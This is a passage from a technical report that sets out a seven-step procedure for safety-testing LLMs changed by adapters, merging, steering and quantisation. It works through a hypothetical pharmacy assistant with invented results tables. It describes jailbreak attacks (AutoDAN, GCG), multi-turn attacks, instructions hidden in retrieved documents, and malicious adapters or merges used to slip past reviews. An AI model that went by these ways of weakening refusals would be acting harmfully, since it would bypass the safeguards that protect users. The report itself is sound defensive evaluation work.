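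Safety judges seem to do particularly badly on answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was only slightly above chance and varied with the attack and the model. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong label. These results overstate the error rate in an ordinary test, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, the easy answers to judge. Still, people rated just 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful, so a deployer should not assume that a flagged answer is harmful.

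Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

At a low ASR, people can read every flagged answer. A test with 585 requests and a measured ASR of 5% produces only about 29. Reading them removes the wrong flags but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the other 556. If a sample of 100 contains no harmful answers, the rule for clean results still allows up to about 3% of the 556 to be harmful, which is as large as the difference the test was meant to detect. A sample of 300 with no harmful answers lowers the limit to about 1%.

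## A test procedure for deployers

The experiments on adapters, merges and steering support a seven-step procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Output | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the components | A list of everything that will run | Reject any component that doesn't match the base model |
| 2. Limit the combinations | A list of permitted combinations | Go no further until the server blocks all others |
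| 3. Screen cheaply | A ranking of combinations by risk | Never approve anything at this step |
| 4. Test the served combination | Scores for the combination and the unmodified model | Discard the scores if the server wasn't running the recorded combination |
| 5. Measure several behaviors | A separate score for each behavior | Reject the combination if any score crosses its limit |
| 6. Vary the strengths | A range of strengths that pass | Reject a combination that passes only at its exact planned strength |
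| 7. Retest and monitor | Dated results and an alarm level | Return to the last tested version if the alarm goes off |

To illustrate the steps, suppose a pharmacy chain is building an assistant on an 8-billion-parameter chat model that it has compressed to 4 bits per weight. The chain has one adapter for medicines, another for a friendlier tone, and a steering vector that makes the model answer in JSON.

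### Step 1: record the components

For each component, the deployer records the base model and its exact version, the component's strength, the layers it applies to and the loading order. The deployer also records a file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, to check whether the component has changed since the last test. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a security community's list of risks for language-model applications, recommends file hashes and a signed inventory because a model's web page can't guarantee where the model came from.

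The record should also include the merging method and the library version, because the same settings can apply adapters at different strengths. A scaling error like the one Pulici and colleagues made could let a merge pass a safety test mainly because its adapters had almost no effect.

Mismatched adapters are common enough to justify this step. Aharon and colleagues rejected two of the four candidate adapters in the Mistral part of their audit. The pharmacy finds that its tone adapter was made for an earlier version of the base model, so it replaces the adapter with one made for the right version.

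### Step 2: limit the combinations

Three components that can each be on or off give eight configurations, but the pharmacy needs only three. Customer chat uses the medicines and tone adapters, a staff form uses the medicines adapter with the JSON vector, and phone app messages use the tone adapter with the JSON vector. The pharmacy blocks every other configuration and fixes the strengths on the server so that requests can't change them. It then sends a request for a blocked configuration to check that the server rejects it.

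A router that mixes adapters separately for each request, such as LoGo, makes such a list impossible to enforce. A deployer who wants automatic selection can instead test a few fixed mixtures and let the router choose among them.

### Step 3: rank the combinations with cheap measurements

Three measurements help a deployer decide what to test first: the size of each component's change, its shift along the refusal direction, and its overlap with the other components. To find the shift, the deployer runs the same harmful requests with and without the component and averages the difference in activations along that direction. In the example, the medicines adapter shifts the model by −0.4, the tone adapter by −0.1 and the JSON vector by −0.3, where negative means away from refusal. The medicines adapter and the JSON vector have the largest combined shift of any pair, −0.7, so the pharmacy tests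 them together first.

None of these measurements can show that a combination is safe. For *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Some were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Scores from a classifier that used the shape and direction of the weight changes correlated with harmful compliance at 0.72. The size of the change alone couldn't separate harmful training from unhelpful training. The classifier also failed completely on adapters that Paul built directly from steering vectors, rating every one healthier than any DPO adapter. A screen calibrated on one maker's adapters may therefore fail on another's.

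The refusal direction can also look intact in a model that has largely stopped refusing harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested models before and after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. In every quantised model whose activations Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, including some that refused far less often than before.

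Low conflict between components doesn't show that a combination is safe either. Two adapters that both weaken refusals don't conflict, but their effects can add up. Lee and colleagues found that only about 16% of the adapter pairs LoGo selected had opposing effects on activations, which they took as a sign that large-scale conflict was unlikely. That finding doesn't rule out pairs that weaken refusals together.

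Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals. It measures how much the refusals' openings and length have changed, since models that refused less often also tended to lose their stock openings. The screen flagged all ten quantised models that had lost refusals while keeping roughly the same text quality, and rated 23 of 45 models as low risk. Kadadekar set the cutoffs on these same models and warns that other systems would need new ones. Kadadekar uses the screen only to decide which models need direct safety tests.

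### Step 4: test what users will get

The test should run on the actual server, with the same quantisation, system prompt and filters that users will get. Quantisation alone can make a model refuse much less often. Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, even though one measure of its text quality rose by 8 points.

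Milder compression did much less damage. Versions with 5 to 8 bits in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger, cites earlier findings that compression can also strengthen refusals by accident. A deployer therefore can't correct a full-precision result by subtracting a fixed amount.

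The deployer needs both the original base model and a base model with the same quantisation as the combination. Comparing the combination with the original gives the total loss of safety, and comparing it with the quantised base shows how much of that loss the components caused. In the example, quantisation hardly changes the base model's scores, so the pharmacy uses the quantised base for both comparisons.

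Deployers also need to compare results with filters on and off. The results with filters on show what users will see, while those with filters off show whether the model itself still refuses. If the refusals come only from the filters, they could fail as soon as someone replaces the filters.

Before trusting any score, the deployer should check that the components are active. On a few prompts, the server's next-token predictions should differ from the base model's and match those of a reference copy built from the recorded list. This would catch the case where vLLM applies neither of two adapters.

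### Step 5: measure more than plain refusals

The pharmacy sends each model 600 plain harmful requests, 600 with jailbreaks and 600 harmless ones. It decided in advance to accept a combination only if the upper end of a 90% interval for the rise in ASR over the base is below 3 points on plain requests and below 5 under jailbreaks. The table gives invented results in percent, based on plausible numbers of answers changing in each direction.

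| What runs | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Upper end of the rise under jailbreaks (points) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 10.0 | – | 4.0 |
| Medicines adapter | 1.5 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Tone adapter | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| JSON vector | 1.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Medicines and tone | 1.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Tone and JSON | 1.5 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
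| Medicines and JSON | 2.0 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

Every component passes alone, but the medicines adapter and the JSON vector fail together. The pair has an ASR of 28% under jailbreaks, compared with the 14.5% expected if their effects added. If the pharmacy had not tested with jailbreaks, it would probably have approved this pair and even preferred it, since it refused the fewest harmless requests.

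Published evaluations of steering methods are unlikely to fill this gap. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Only two included tests of closely related behavior, such as whether a model steered to refuse less still refuses harmful requests, and none included tests of whether that behavior survives jailbreaks.

Testing against one kind of jailbreak is not enough. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering-based safety method, also tested a simple steering vector on Qwen2-1.5B. The vector lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 6.25% on plain requests and from 27.5% to 7.5% against the AutoDAN attack, but against GCG it rose slightly, from 47.5% to 51.25%.

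Testing harm recognition separately helps explain a failure. The simplest way is to ask the model to label each request as harmful or harmless. If the failing pair labels 96% of the harmful requests correctly and the base model labels 97%, the pair can still recognise harm when asked, so the fault probably lies in turning recognition into refusal. If recognition had also fallen, a repair that relies on the model's ability to recognise harm would be less likely to work.

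Tests should cover conversations and tool use if the assistant supports them. The pharmacy can split a harmful request over several turns, make the request after a long harmless conversation, or hide instructions in a document that the assistant retrieves. The pharmacy should score the assistant's actions as well as its text, because a model can write a refusal and still place the order.

Deployers need to count unreadable answers separately because judges classify them differently. When Paul's steering-derived adapters made a model repeat the same tokens, Llama Guard labelled the gibberish unsafe but HarmBench's classifier did not, so the attack success rate measured with Llama Guard was inflated.

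### Step 6: vary the strengths

A combination may pass at the planned strengths and fail just above or below them. The drop can be sharp, as it was with Gudipudi and colleagues' safety adapter. Higher strength isn't always safer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering two small Qwen3 models towards refusal made them refuse more unsafe requests up to a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, but refusals fell almost to zero at higher strengths. False refusals also rose, reaching about 52% for the larger model on XSTest.

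Very strong steering can also make a model pass a safety test for the wrong reason. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steered a Llama model to follow its system prompt over conflicting instructions. At high strengths, some attempts to hijack the model failed only because its output had become incoherent. The average score didn't reveal this, so the paper recommends checking each category of test separately.

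*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) gives a useful rule for choosing an adapter's strength. The rule is to test the adapter at quarter, half, three-quarter and full strength, then use the highest strength that passes along with every strength below it, or switch the adapter off if none qualifies. The paper used this rule to limit losses on ordinary tasks, with a statistical correction for testing four strengths. The rule reduced those losses but did not meet the paper's strictest criterion for controlling risk, so the chosen strength still needs a fresh test.

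The pharmacy tries the rule on its failing pair, keeping the medicines adapter at full strength and changing only the vector:

| Strength of JSON vector | ASR, jailbreaks (%) | Valid JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 66 |
| 0.75 | 20.0 | 78 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 90 |

Half strength is the highest vector setting that passes, but at that strength a third of the forms would be invalid. The pharmacy instead removes the vector and puts an instruction to use JSON in the system prompt. The tone adapter with the vector had passed only narrowly, so the pharmacy makes the same change there. Both changes create new combinations, which the pharmacy tests on new requests.

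A small difference in refusal rate between two steering strengths may come from the wording of the prompts. In pilot runs for *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study that predicts how well steering will work, rewording the prompts alone moved the refusal rate by 3 or 4 points, so the researchers counted only shifts of at least 10 points as effects of steering. A deployer with a limit below 10 points should use the same prompt wording at every strength.

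### Step 7: retest and monitor

Any change to the recorded list, such as a library update, a different quantisation or an edited system prompt, creates a new combination to test. A deployer who can't run the full test immediately can keep serving the old version until the new one passes.

Deployers monitor a system in use to find problems that the tests missed. NIST (2026) consulted about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies on monitoring AI systems. Participants described a lack of standards, uncertainty about what to measure, and no clear plan for responding when something looks wrong. Specific difficulties included baselines, alarm thresholds and gradual drift.

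The pharmacy can avoid some of these problems by setting its alarm threshold before launch. Suppose the assistant gets 50,000 requests a week and refuses 1.2% of them, or 600. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 75, so a fall to 500 deserves investigation. But the fall could also mean that users sent fewer harmful requests that week. To check, the pharmacy sends the same private set of harmful and harmless requests every week. If the assistant also refuses fewer of the harmful requests in that set, the model or its software has probably changed.

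### Costs and alternatives

Testing the seven models in the example means generating 12,600 answers, which takes little compute at this model size. Reviewing them takes more effort. Even a perfect judge would flag 654 harmful answers, and a person would need about 22 hours to check them at two minutes each. Multi-turn tests and each further combination add to that, so removing a component can save more work than improving the testing method.

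A deployer who loads only one adapter per request avoids combining adapters. The pharmacy's customers would then get either the medicines adapter or the friendlier tone. A steering vector or the system prompt could still interact with the loaded adapter. If the assistant switches adapters during a conversation, its context will include answers generated with the previous one, so the deployer should test such a switch.

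Deployers can also train one adapter on all the data, including examples of refusals. This leaves them a single component to test, and the training can correct conflicts between tasks. But each new combination needs another training run, so joint training suits a few stable products better than many optional combinations. *Palette* (2026), a method that lets authorised users relax refusals in chosen subjects, avoids this retraining. It trains each adapter to leave the model's activations almost unchanged outside its own subject, so deployers can add the adapters together.

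An instruction in the prompt is the easiest replacement for a formatting vector because anyone can read and change it. In some of Kang and colleagues' tests, instructions also worked better than steering. An instruction to use JSON may still weaken refusals by changing how an answer begins, so it needs the same tests. If software forces every answer into a fixed JSON structure, that structure should include a field for refusals, or the model may have no valid way to refuse.

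### Official guidance

Official bodies advise deployers to retest a model after changing it, but give little advice on testing several components together. NIST's AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, recommends verifying that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls. It also recommends reassessing risks after fine-tuning another company's model, or when using one for a purpose that the original tests did not cover. NIST advises deployers to document parameter adjustments and other modifications, and notes that access to the untuned model helps in tracing problems. These recommendations support comparing a modified model with its base, but they don't mention adapters, merging or steering by name.

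In its 2025 list, OWASP warns that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a safe base model and that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. It recommends extensive adversarial testing for the planned use, since someone can fine-tune a model to do well on published benchmarks. These warnings mainly concern tampering, whereas the pharmacy's failing pair involved no attacker. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August, which ranks supply-chain risks fourth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

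Newer guidance on testing leaves much of this gap open. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes tests of refusals and other safeguards. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A deployer could use it to plan tests of a combination, but the announcement gives no specific procedure for testing combinations. The case for testing whole systems has industry support. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agreed with NIST that AI systems are hard to divide into parts that are easier to evaluate.

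### Who is responsible

The pharmacy's base model, adapters and vector could come from four different makers, none of whom has seen the combination. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the EU's AI Act does not address who is responsible for compliance when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines, but they are not legally binding.

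Under those guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from another law firm, calls that figure indicative and says the core test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the modifier has to document only the change and any new training data, not the whole model.

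An ordinary adapter falls far below the compute threshold. For example, training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes roughly a millionth of the compute used to train its base model on 15 trillion. Merging and steering need even less. Yet the experiments show that such changes can remove most of a model's refusals, so the compute threshold is a poor guide to whether a combination needs a safety test. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that fine-tuning on fairly small datasets has quickly had a material effect on models' capabilities, too.

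The pharmacy remains responsible for its assistant even if it stays below the threshold. The Commission distinguishes companies that provide a model from those that build it into an AI system, and the latter have their own obligations under the Act. Model providers must normally give these companies documentation about the model's capabilities, limitations and integration, but providers of free, open-source models may be exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The pharmacy may therefore have to ask each maker for test results, and even then only the pharmacy could test all the components together.
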